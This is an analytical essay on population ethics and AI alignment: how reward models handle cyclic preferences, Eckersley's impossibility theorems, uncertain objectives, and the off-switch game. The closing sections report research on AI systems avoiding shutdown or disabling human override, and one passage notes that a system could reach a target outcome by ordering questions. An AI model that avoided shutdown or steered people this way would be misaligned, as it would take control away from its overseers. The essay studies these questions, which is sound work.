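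The fitting procedure still produces scores, which are the ones that make the observed answers most probable. With these scores, each population's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A won 80 comparisons against B and 20 against A+, for a total of 100 out of 200, and B and A+ also won 100 each. Equal scores predict exactly 100 wins for each population, and any unequal scores fit the answers less well.

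| Comparison | Full cycle: answers | Full cycle: prediction | Even split on A and A+: answers | Even split on A and A+: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 80% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| B preferred to A+ | 80% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| A+ preferred to A | 80% | 50% | 50% | 30% |

In the full cycle, the reward model learns the same scores as it would if everyone had chosen at random. A system trained on those scores would treat the three populations as interchangeable. If A+ were slightly easier to bring about, the system would choose it, even though four in five people prefer B to A+.

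Disagreement among people with transitive rankings could not produce a cycle this strong, because each of them can agree with at most two of the three majority judgments. If each judgment has 80% support, the average person agrees with 2.4 of them, so at least 40% of people must hold all three. The conflict lost in the equal scores is therefore within many individuals as well as between them.

The right half of the table is closer to Parfit's original paradox, where the judgment is only that A+ is not worse than A. If people split evenly on that pair, the fitted scores predict that 70% of them prefer A to A+. The fit in effect drops the judgment that A+ is not worse, although no developer decided this. If the developers had never asked about A and A+, the scores would predict 94%, because two four-to-one preferences multiply to sixteen to one.

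Xing points out that the scores depend on which pairs people see as well as on what they value. In the full cycle, if people compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, A gets the highest score and B the lowest. The model then predicts that about 64% of people prefer A+ to B, but 80% prefer B.

It is uncertain how often people's choices form cycles in practice. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) cites many studies that found cycles, along with others that dispute how common they are. Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Excluding ties and pairs of models that were rarely compared left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average. This is enough to reject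 the hypothesis that any single set of scores generated the votes (*p* = 0.008). But counting ties as half a win weakens the result, and the cycles may come from pooling different people's votes on different questions. So single scores seem to lose little when people rate ordinary chatbot answers. This gives little reason to expect the same for populations, where philosophers have found comparisons that incline many people towards cyclic judgments.

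A more flexible model can record a cycle. Zhang and colleagues give each answer a list of numbers instead of one score. With two numbers per option, one can place A, B and A+ at equal distances around a circle so that each beats the next. They built four sets of cyclic comparisons from rated chatbot answers, such as one in which honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness and helpfulness beats honesty. A Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 62.9% of the preferences correctly, while theirs predicted all of them. (The test used the same collection of data as the training, but different pairs.)

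But a system that predicts the cycle perfectly still has to choose a population. Some methods for handling cyclic preferences look for the policy that does best against any rival. For the full cycle above, that policy picks each option a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. Randomising makes sense when an opponent is trying to exploit you, but it is an odd way to decide how many people should live.

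People may also split almost evenly because an important difference between the options is hard to notice, which Xing distinguishes from the options being close in value. Differences that are hard to notice can distort the scores even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose 60% of people prefer the best of three options to the second best, 60% prefer the best to the worst, and 88% prefer the second best to the worst. The second best then gets the highest score because so many people prefer it to the worst. If Huemer is right that people cannot picture large numbers, the difference between A and Z may be hard to notice in this way. More answers to the same question would not help, because they would have the same fault.

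### People who cannot take part

Only people who are alive can choose or answer questions. Eckersley therefore worries about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine helps a person while inferring the objective from that person's behaviour. By pooling the preferences of existing people, such a method may commit a system to the view that only they matter. He warns that this could lead to what economists call a dictatorship of the present, in which, roughly, the welfare of generations far enough in the future never changes the ranking.

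Suppose ten people each have a welfare level of 100. They can rise to 101 and have no successors, or fall to 99 and have a thousand successors at 90. If each of them considers only their own welfare, they will all choose to have no successors. A machine that learned from this choice would rank the first outcome higher, although its total welfare is 1,010, compared with 90,990 in the second.

Living people often care about later generations, and their answers can reflect this. But later generations then count only as much as living people want them to, and the choice between the two outcomes also affects living people's own welfare.

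Different choices affect different people, so estimating the missing people's preferences requires deciding whose preferences to include. That decision largely determines the ranking. If one includes everybody who would exist in either outcome and treats never existing as a welfare of 0, adding up their gains and losses gives the same ranking as the total view.

If one instead counts only people who would exist in both outcomes, much as Temkin's Narrow Person-Affecting View does, B still beats A+ and A still beats B. If the original ten rise to 101 in A+, then A+ beats A, which completes the cycle again. Everyone is consistent and cares only about their own welfare, but the cycle arises because the ten extra people count in one comparison and not in the other two.

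### Disagreement that more data does not remove

People who have thought about population ethics for years disagree about which condition to give up. Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, Blackorby and colleagues accept the Sadistic Conclusion, and Parfit gave up completeness. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Greaves's remark that choosing a population axiology seems to be a matter of choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to abandon. Knutsson (2024), however, denies that the subject is especially difficult and thinks that largely correct answers have already been published.

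Suppose that half of the people who rate populations hold the total view and half hold the average view. Asked to compare ten people at welfare level 100 with 2,000 people at level 1, the first group will prefer the larger population and the second the smaller. In a random sample of a hundred answers, the share preferring the larger population would typically be within about five percentage points of one half, and in a sample of a million, within about a twentieth of a point. More data makes the estimate of the split more precise but does not reduce the disagreement. If 60% of the raters held the total view instead, the larger population would get the higher score, so the verdict on something very like the Repugnant Conclusion could depend on whom the developers hired.

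In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that such disagreement makes universal moral alignment impossible. In their model, each group finds every possible action either acceptable or unacceptable, and a system is universally aligned only if every group accepts every action it might take. If three groups each accept only one action, and each accepts a different one, a system that averages their views by picking each action a third of the time will do something unacceptable to any given group two thirds of the time.

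The argument is correct given the definition, but the definition is very demanding. The result holds only when no action is acceptable to everybody, and people who disagree about one action may still all accept another. People also live under laws they voted against without thinking those laws illegitimate. Habib and colleagues themselves want developers to pay more attention to fair procedures for handling disagreement and less to finding one correct set of values.

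Populations are a hard case for any such procedure. A company can offer users chatbots with different values, but it cannot give each user a different future world population.

Developers could instead aim for the judgments people would reach after careful reflection. But the survey experiments suggest that different kinds of reflection could lead people to different rankings, so developers would have to decide which kind to rely on.

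### Population questions put to language models

Language models do give answers when someone asks them to compare populations, but there seems to be no systematic experiment on what they answer.

The most direct test is Opper's *Should we choose World Z over World A?*, an undated poll of six models that include Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. World A has ten billion people with extremely good lives, and World Z has 100 trillion people with lives barely worth living. Five of the six chose World Z. However, the question was which world to create to maximise total happiness, which amounts to an instruction to use the total view. All five cited this goal as a reason for their answer, and Claude Opus 4.8 added that World Z was morally unattractive. The models had also seen one another's arguments. The poll shows that they can apply the total view when told to, but it is very weak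 evidence of how they would rank the two worlds otherwise.

The blogger dynomight put twelve moral puzzles to eight models and 1,547 readers. In one, an AI system can create a copy of the Earth and everyone on it at a time when people are generally happy, but asking anyone first would make the copying impossible. The copy would double the value of the population on the total view and leave it unchanged on the average view. But dynomight asked what percentage of Western adults would approve, so the models were predicting opinions rather than judging the act themselves. Their predictions were broadly similar to the readers', though more scattered for stranger puzzles like this one. No survey of Western adults was available to check either group's predictions.

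*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) is a more formal study of 15 models, but it covers other parts of utilitarian ethics. The models tended to reject harming some people to benefit others, and strongly endorsed giving equal weight to everyone's good. Supporters of the total view and of the average view could accept both positions.

A more informative experiment would ask a model to compare A with B, B with A+, and A+ with A in separate conversations, without naming a goal. It would also vary the wording and the order of the options. Consistent answers would suggest that training had given the model a ranking of these populations, while cyclic answers would suggest that it had reproduced the conflict in human judgments.

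### Eckersley on learned objectives

Eckersley argues that learning an objective does not avoid the impossibility theorems. If a trained network gives every population a number, it ranks populations completely and transitively, because numbers are ordered that way. The 2000 theorem applies to all such rankings, whether a philosopher wrote the formula or a network learned it from examples. So the network's ranking must violate at least one of the six conditions at every stage of training.

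He adds that the conflict will also appear in the training data. Human supervisors who find all the conditions plausible will express different conditions in different pairwise choices, and those choices will be inconsistent. As the Bradley-Terry examples show, how the fitting procedure settles the conflict may then depend on which pairs the supervisors happened to compare. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible at present to build a system that openly adopts one of the disputed conclusions, given so much uncertainty and so little political agreement. A system that learns its ranking from human choices may still end up with one of these conclusions, without anybody knowing which.

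His argument holds only if the network gives each population a single number. A reward model for a chatbot scores an answer to a particular question, so population A could get a high score when the alternative is B and a low score when the alternative is A+. Such a model can match the full cycle, provided that each comparison is a separate question. This is much like Temkin's Essentially Comparative View and has the same drawback. The theorem no longer applies, but a system guided by those scores could move from A to A+, then to B, then back to A, and count each move as an improvement.

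The theorem also does not establish which populations the violation involves. They might all be far larger than any the system will ever deal with, which would make a learned ranking less dangerous in practice. But developers who do not know which condition the ranking violates will find it hard to tell whether this is the case.

### Could a system avoid ranking populations?

One reply is that present systems rarely face such choices. Eckersley calls this "small-scale evasion". He grants that the stakes are lower, but says the same tensions already affect decisions in government offices and in the software that supports them. A program that allocates a hospital's budget, for example, may have to trade off length of life, quality of life and fertility.

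Health services often measure benefits in years of life, adjusted for quality. Suppose a sum of money can either pay for fertility treatment that gives one couple a child who will live eighty good years, or relieve the pain of twenty existing patients, which is worth two good years to each. If the child's life counts, fertility treatment provides eighty years and pain relief provides forty. Otherwise, pain relief is better unless the parents benefit a great deal. A programmer who leaves the child's life out of the calculation has taken a position on population ethics, perhaps without noticing.

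Such a choice does not always depend on the ranking. Arrhenius and colleagues suggest that all population axiologies might recommend the same option in climate policy, and the same might be true of many decisions that AI systems help to make. Where the rankings agree, a system does not need to identify the correct one. But someone has to check that they agree, and they may disagree in the hospital example.

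A system could also follow norms instead of trying to bring about the best population. It could obey the law, keep to medical guidelines and never try to influence how many children people have. The theorems don't rule this out, because they concern which outcomes are better, not which acts are permissible. This is a good reply for most systems in use, which have no reason to compare whole populations.

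It is less reassuring for a system with broad powers over a long period. Norms often permit several actions that would lead to very different populations, and a series of permitted steps can lead to an outcome nobody wanted. Suppose one norm allows adding people with good lives when no one loses, and another allows helping the worse off when they gain more than the better off lose. Together, these norms would permit every round of Parfit's chain towards Z. One could add a norm against ending up with lives barely worth living, but writing it would require a judgment about how to weigh the number of people against how well they live.

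Finally, a system could leave such decisions to people. This respects their authority and lets them change their minds later. Eckersley agrees that human feedback helps, but warns that people often overlook important principles and can make chains of decisions with bad consequences. They may also be too slow to question what a program recommends.

Asking people also gives considerable influence to whoever chooses the order of the questions. Suppose the same people prefer A to B, B to A+, and A+ to A. The system asks them to compare two populations, then to compare the winner with the one left over:

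| First question | Winner | Second question | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A or A+ | A+ |
| B or A+ | B | B or A | A |
| A+ or A | A+ | A+ or B | B |

Any of the three populations can win, and in every case a majority has approved both steps. A system with a target result could reach it by asking honest questions in a suitable order. Even a system without a target has to start with some pair. It could instead ask all three questions before anyone acts, and show people that their answers form a cycle. People would still have to decide what to do, but they would know about this conflict, which equal scores for the three populations would hide.

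## Giving an AI system an uncertain or partial objective

A system that gives every population one score must violate at least one condition of each impossibility theorem. Eckersley therefore proposes that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a utility function in the strict sense. Their objective could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked or spread probability over several rankings. For each option, he proves a theorem that sets a minimum on how much uncertainty the conflict between the conditions requires.

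### Leaving comparisons open

Some training methods let people answer that they don't know which of two options is better, or that they don't mind. Developers usually treat the first answer as no information and the second as a sign that the options are about equally good. Eckersley thinks such answers sometimes mean that the person is torn between objectives that can't be traded off against each other. A partial order can record this, because it allows two outcomes to be incomparable.

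Suppose that *n* requirements form a cycle. The first outcome must be at least as good as the second, the second at least as good as the third, and so on until the last must be at least as good as the first. (At least one requirement has to say "better", a detail missing from Eckersley's formal statement. Otherwise a ranking could meet them all by calling every outcome equally good.) It would be convenient to pick the least plausible requirement and make only that pair incomparable. The first theorem rules this out:

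1. Suppose every requirement except the last holds, so that w₁ ≽ w₂ ≽ … ≽ wₙ.
2. By transitivity, w₁ ≽ wₙ.
3. So w₁ and wₙ are comparable after all, and the last pair cannot be the gap.

A cycle has no starting point, so the same argument works for any other pair. Unless the ranking contradicts some requirement outright, it must leave at least two pairs incomparable.

Two can be enough. In the worked example of Ng's proof, the critical range from 0 to 10 makes A incomparable with both A+ and Z but still ranks Z above A+.

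Eckersley says that a requirement is "uncertainly satisfied" when the two populations it compares are incomparable. This is too lenient for the Quality condition, which a ranking still breaks if it leaves A and Z incomparable. Dominance Addition requires only that A+ not be worse than A, so incomparability fully satisfies it. A ranking with two incomparable pairs in the four-condition theorem's cycle may therefore break only one condition.

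### Probabilities over rankings

For the second theorem, suppose that some complete and transitive ranking is correct and the system assigns probabilities to the candidates. Let pᵢ be the probability that the correct ranking breaks requirement *i* of the cycle. Every candidate breaks at least one requirement, so its whole probability goes into at least one of these numbers, and

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≥ 1

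If *n* numbers add up to at least 1, they cannot all be below 1/*n*. So the system must give at least one requirement a probability of 1/*n* or more of being broken.

Eckersley derives the same bound with a longer argument. The first *n* − 1 requirements all hold with a probability of at least 1 − (p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁), and whenever they do, the last one is broken. The largest of the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is as small as possible when they all equal some *p*. Then *p* ≥ 1 − (*n* − 1)*p*, which gives *p* ≥ 1/*n*.

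For three requirements, the system can reach the bound by giving equal weight to the three rankings that each break one link. Take the full cycle, in which A should be better than B, B better than A+, and A+ better than A:

| Ranking, best first | Probability | Requirement it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, A+ | 1/3 | A+ is better than A |
| B, A+, A | 1/3 | A is better than B |
| A+, A, B | 1/3 | B is better than A+ |

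Each requirement holds with probability 2/3, and no other set of weights gives the least likely requirement a higher probability. If a system reported 80% for all three, those figures could not be probabilities over consistent rankings, because the chances of violating each requirement would add up to only 60%, and they must add up to at least 100%.

The bound doesn't determine how to distribute the doubt among the conditions. Someone who is certain of Egalitarian Dominance, for instance, must give at least one of the other three conditions of the four-condition theorem a probability of 1/3 or more of being false. Eckersley also remarks that Broome's theory of a vague neutral level appears to satisfy his bounds, but every consistent set of probabilities satisfies a lower bound of this kind. If one spreads probability evenly over critical levels from 0 to 10, the level is almost certainly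 positive, so the Sadistic Conclusion is almost certainly true. This distribution satisfies the bound even though it gives the condition that rules out the Sadistic Conclusion practically no chance of being true.

### Whether Arrhenius's proof is a cycle

Eckersley applies his theorems to Arrhenius's theorem of 2000, but he restates two of its conclusions in stronger forms. Arrhenius needs only one case in which it is better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare. Eckersley's Sadistic Conclusion implies that adding a few horribly tortured people to a very happy population would be preferable to any sufficiently large addition of people with positive welfare. In his workshop version, the large group is "almost-as-happy people". Arrhenius also needs only one unequal population that is better than an equal one with higher average welfare, while Eckersley lists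 the Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, which says that there is such an unequal population for every equal population of two or more people. Arrhenius uses that version only as an objection to Sider's GV.

A stronger conclusion is easier to avoid, and the theorem is false as Eckersley words it. Critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 10 avoids all six of his conclusions. On this view, adding a million people at welfare level 50 raises a population's value by 40 million, so adding tortured people instead is never better. A footnote in his paper allows the added people to be only slightly above neutral, which suggests that he meant something closer to Arrhenius's claim. Restoring Arrhenius's wording makes the theorem true again.

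The form of the proof causes more trouble. Eckersley assumes that each condition requires a fixed comparison between two outcomes, but the Addition Principle is conditional. It applies only if adding some group would be bad. With the figures used earlier, the other five conditions give this series, from best to worst:

1. Ten people at 100
2. 1,515 people at 4
3. Ten people at 100 and 1,505 at 3
4. 1,515 people at 2
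5. Fifteen people at 100 and 1,500 at 1
6. Fifteen people at 100 and one at −1
7. Ten people at 100 and six at 4

Each population in the series is at least as good as the next, and the third is strictly better than the fourth, so the first is better than the seventh. Adding the six people is therefore bad, which is the condition for applying the Addition Principle. The principle requires the seventh population to be at least as good as the third, but the series implies that the third is better than the seventh.

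If the first population is incomparable with all the others and the rest of the series is unchanged, adding the six people is no longer bad. The Addition Principle then requires nothing, and the contradiction disappears. Only the condition about the Repugnant Conclusion fails, although Eckersley's theorem implies that at least two conditions must. Arrhenius words the Repugnant Conclusion condition only as a prohibition, and in that form it does not fail either. The first theorem therefore does not cover the 2000 proof, though it does cover the four-condition theorem, whose requirements form a cycle.

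The second theorem still holds if one counts conditions instead of links. Every complete and transitive ranking violates at least one of the six conditions, so at least one condition has a probability of 1/6 or more of being violated. The total view, the average view, maximin, maximax, complete indifference and the artificial ranking with a threshold at 80 each violate exactly one condition, and no two violate the same one. Giving these six rankings equal weight reaches the bound, though few people would want to give a sixth of their confidence to complete indifference, the view that all populations are equally good. Counting conditions also gives a much stronger bound for the 2011 theorem. The proof has so many small steps that 1/*n* is practically zero, but the theorem has only five conditions, so the bound is 1/5 (given Thomas's correction).

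*Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019) replies to Eckersley that the impossibility theorems do not apply to utility functions that depend on mental states. It argues that it is a mistake to rank outcomes without regard to one's own feelings and then call the resulting order "repugnant". The paper agrees that using an ordinary consequentialist function in an AI system would be a safety risk. But if a function that depends on mental states still gives each population one number, the 2000 theorem applies to it, whatever feelings went into that number. The theorem does not apply only if the ranking changes with the state of whoever is judging, and then the ranking can again contain cycles.

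### Acting without a settled ranking

Eckersley thinks the largest difficulty with partial orders is knowing what a system should do when its options are incomparable. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, search for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie, but he considers none of these ideal.

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, perhaps a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The parliament acts only if its members largely agree. Dale and Saad expect its mistakes to be mostly failures to act, which people can correct later. But inaction also leads to one population rather than another. If the members held the three rankings in the table above, they would never agree unanimously on a change, so whichever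 population was already on the way would come about. People also cannot always make up for a delay, as with a warming climate.

Asking people works better if they can say they can't choose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, note that the usual training methods force a choice between two answers. They prove that people forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the machine, because they may choose differently next time.

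For a system that assigns probabilities to rankings, Eckersley suggests taking the option most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. In the table each population has a one in three chance of being best, so this system would always ask. Another rule picks at random from the options that are likely enough to be best. He likes that this rule's mistakes would not systematically favour one objective.

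Both rules evaluate all the options together, which is necessary to avoid cycles. In the table, A+ is better than A, B is better than A+, and A is better than B, each with probability 2/3. A system that switched whenever the alternative was probably better would therefore cycle through the three options forever, even though every ranking it considers is transitive.

Partial orders have a similar trap. With a critical range from 0 to 10, compare three plans:

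| Plan | Value at *c* = 0 | Value at *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Ten people at 99 and ten at 5 | 1,040 | 840 |
| Ten people at 99 | 990 | 890 |

The second plan is incomparable with both others, so a system that may swap incomparable plans can go from the first to the second to the third, making ten people worse off for nothing. It could avoid this by remembering the plans it gave up and refusing any plan worse than one of them. Eckersley mentions that systems that learn their objectives may need to keep such records.

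These rules also assume that the system can tell when two options are incomparable. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents cannot, because they are designed as optimisers. If an agent adds up weighted objectives, one option always scores at least as high as the other. The main alternative is to list every option that no other option beats on all objectives, but such a list mixes incomparable options with equally good ones, and could even include pairs where the choice is obvious, such as preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Wang adds that a person can sometimes settle a hard choice by deliberating and coming to care more about one thing, but an agent that cannot revise its own objectives can only pick arbitrarily. Letting it revise them would give it a kind of autonomy many people would not want it to have.

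### Weighing theories by credence

The most familiar way to act under uncertainty is to maximise expected value. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, include a version for machines that multiplies each moral theory's value for an option by the probability of that theory and adds up the results. For populations, this gives

EV(X) = Σ (credence in ranking *i*) × Vᵢ(X)

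This is again one number for each population, so the 2000 theorem applies to a system that maximises it.

Greaves and Ord show which of the conditions it is likely to break. They first need a common scale, because a total and an average are not in the same units. In their example, one population has four people at welfare level 50 and another has sixteen at level 25. With equal credence in the total and average views, the second population has the higher expected value, because its total is 200 higher and its average is only 25 lower. Multiplying all of the average view's values by a million doesn't change how that view ranks populations, but it gives the first population the higher expected value.

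But on any fixed scale, the expected-value ranking follows the total view once the populations are large enough. Suppose a system has 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view, and everyone in the world has welfare of 100. Adding one person at 50 raises the total by 50 and lowers the average of *N* people by 50/(*N* + 1). If a unit counts the same on both views, the addition increases expected value as soon as *N* exceeds 98. Counting the average view's units a million times as heavily only raises that threshold to about 99 million. Greaves and Ord observe that this reverses Hurka's idea that an extra person matters most when there are few people.

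The same system would prefer 10,802 people at 1 to ten people at 100, although it is 99% confident in a view on which the ten are far better. In large populations, it behaves as if it held a critical-level view whose level is the average of all the critical levels it takes seriously, weighted by credence. A system with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical level of 50 behaves as if the level were 10. It would then prefer a large enough population of lives slightly above that level to any given population.

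Greaves and Ord also consider realistic numbers. Suppose seven billion people could each give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, and that humanity would otherwise have another 10,000 centuries with seven billion people in each. Together they would give up 7 million lifetimes of welfare for an expected gain of 700 million. If the rival view counts only people who already exist, the sacrifice is worth making as long as credence in the total view is at least about 1% of credence in the rival.

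Some philosophers, including Broome, deny that values on different theories can be compared, in which case this method cannot be used. Others would rescale the theories so that each has equal influence, for example by giving their values the same variance. Greaves and Ord accept that this makes it harder for the total view to dominate real decisions, but rescaling does not remove the result about very large imaginary populations.

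Another reply compares the argument to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward. You surely have some tiny credence that he is telling the truth, so if the promised reward is large enough, the rule of maximising expected value requires you to hand over the wallet. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the rule in such extreme cases. Greaves and Ord think the extinction case is more like buying home insurance, because an honest inquirer should give at least 1% credence to the total view or something like it. They are less sure about the preference for huge populations of poor lives, which would follow from any credence above zero. In that case they find it much more reasonable to conclude that the rule is at fault, though they would rather modify it for extreme cases than abandon it.

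The total view also has competitors whose stakes grow just as fast with population size. *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* (Rozendal 2019) points to asymmetric views, which give suffering extra weight. Suppose nine in ten future people will have a welfare level of 10 and one in ten a level of −20. Each extra person then adds 7 on average on the total view, but subtracts 11 on a view that gives negative welfare ten times the weight. If credence in the second view is above 7/18, or about 39%, a larger future has a lower expected value however large it gets.

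Greaves and Ord set aside incomplete or cyclic rankings because these are hard to fit into the method. So a system that took Temkin or the later Parfit seriously could not calculate an expected value until someone decided how to represent their views as numbers.

### Moral certainty and the power of others

Eckersley's case for uncertainty does not rest only on population ethics. An agent with a specific goal may have a reason to remove anyone who could interfere with it, and he suspects that this is closely tied to moral certainty. He compares it to totalitarian politics, which has often rested on claims to know the best way for events to unfold. He offers two conjectures:

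- **Totalitarian convergence:** powerful agents with mathematically certain, open-ended objectives that always favour more of something will try to disable or disempower other agents in all or almost all cases.
- **Pluralistic non-convergence:** powerful agents with mathematically uncertain objectives will not do so, unless those other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

He proves neither conjecture, and it is unclear how they apply to a system that maximises expected value over several rankings. The second seems to cover such a system because its ranking is uncertain, but the first seems to cover it too, because it acts exactly like a system that is certain of one formula, the weighted sum. Uncertainty also doesn't help much if the same resources would be useful under every ranking the system considers.

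Uncertainty matters more when the system expects to learn from people. In the off-switch game, introduced by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine can act at once or let a person decide whether to stop it. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Deferring to someone who always judges the action correctly is worth 6, because that person blocks it when it is bad. If the person errs 40% of the time, deferring is worth only 2. At 50% it is worth 1, so the machine does better by ignoring them. Forced choices make people look irrational, so they can weaken the machine's reason to defer. When Benavoli and colleagues model such a game with people of limited rationality, the machine stays under human supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they want.

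*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override hinders an agent with a settled goal, whatever the goal is, which fits the first conjecture. It accepts the off-switch game as a limited exception, which holds only if the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated and the agent regards people's interventions as good evidence about its objective. Even then, an agent that can get the same evidence elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and decide afterwards.

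Private information weakens the second conjecture further. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study cases where the machine and the person know different things. They find that even a machine assisting a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, because the person might stop a good action without knowing something that only the machine knows. Avoiding shutdown is much less drastic than disabling people, but it takes a decision away from them even though, in these cases, they don't threaten anyone's objectives.

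The first conjecture has possible exceptions too. Benavoli and colleagues describe a machine that puts obeying a shutdown instruction above everything else, just as the first number in Carlson's ordered pairs outranks the second. It could be completely certain of its other goals and still let people switch it off. Eckersley excludes objectives finely tuned to preserve all other agents, though he is unsure whether anyone could define one. Benavoli and colleagues need only one instruction to take priority, but they admit that even this would be hard for a machine to learn from people's choices.
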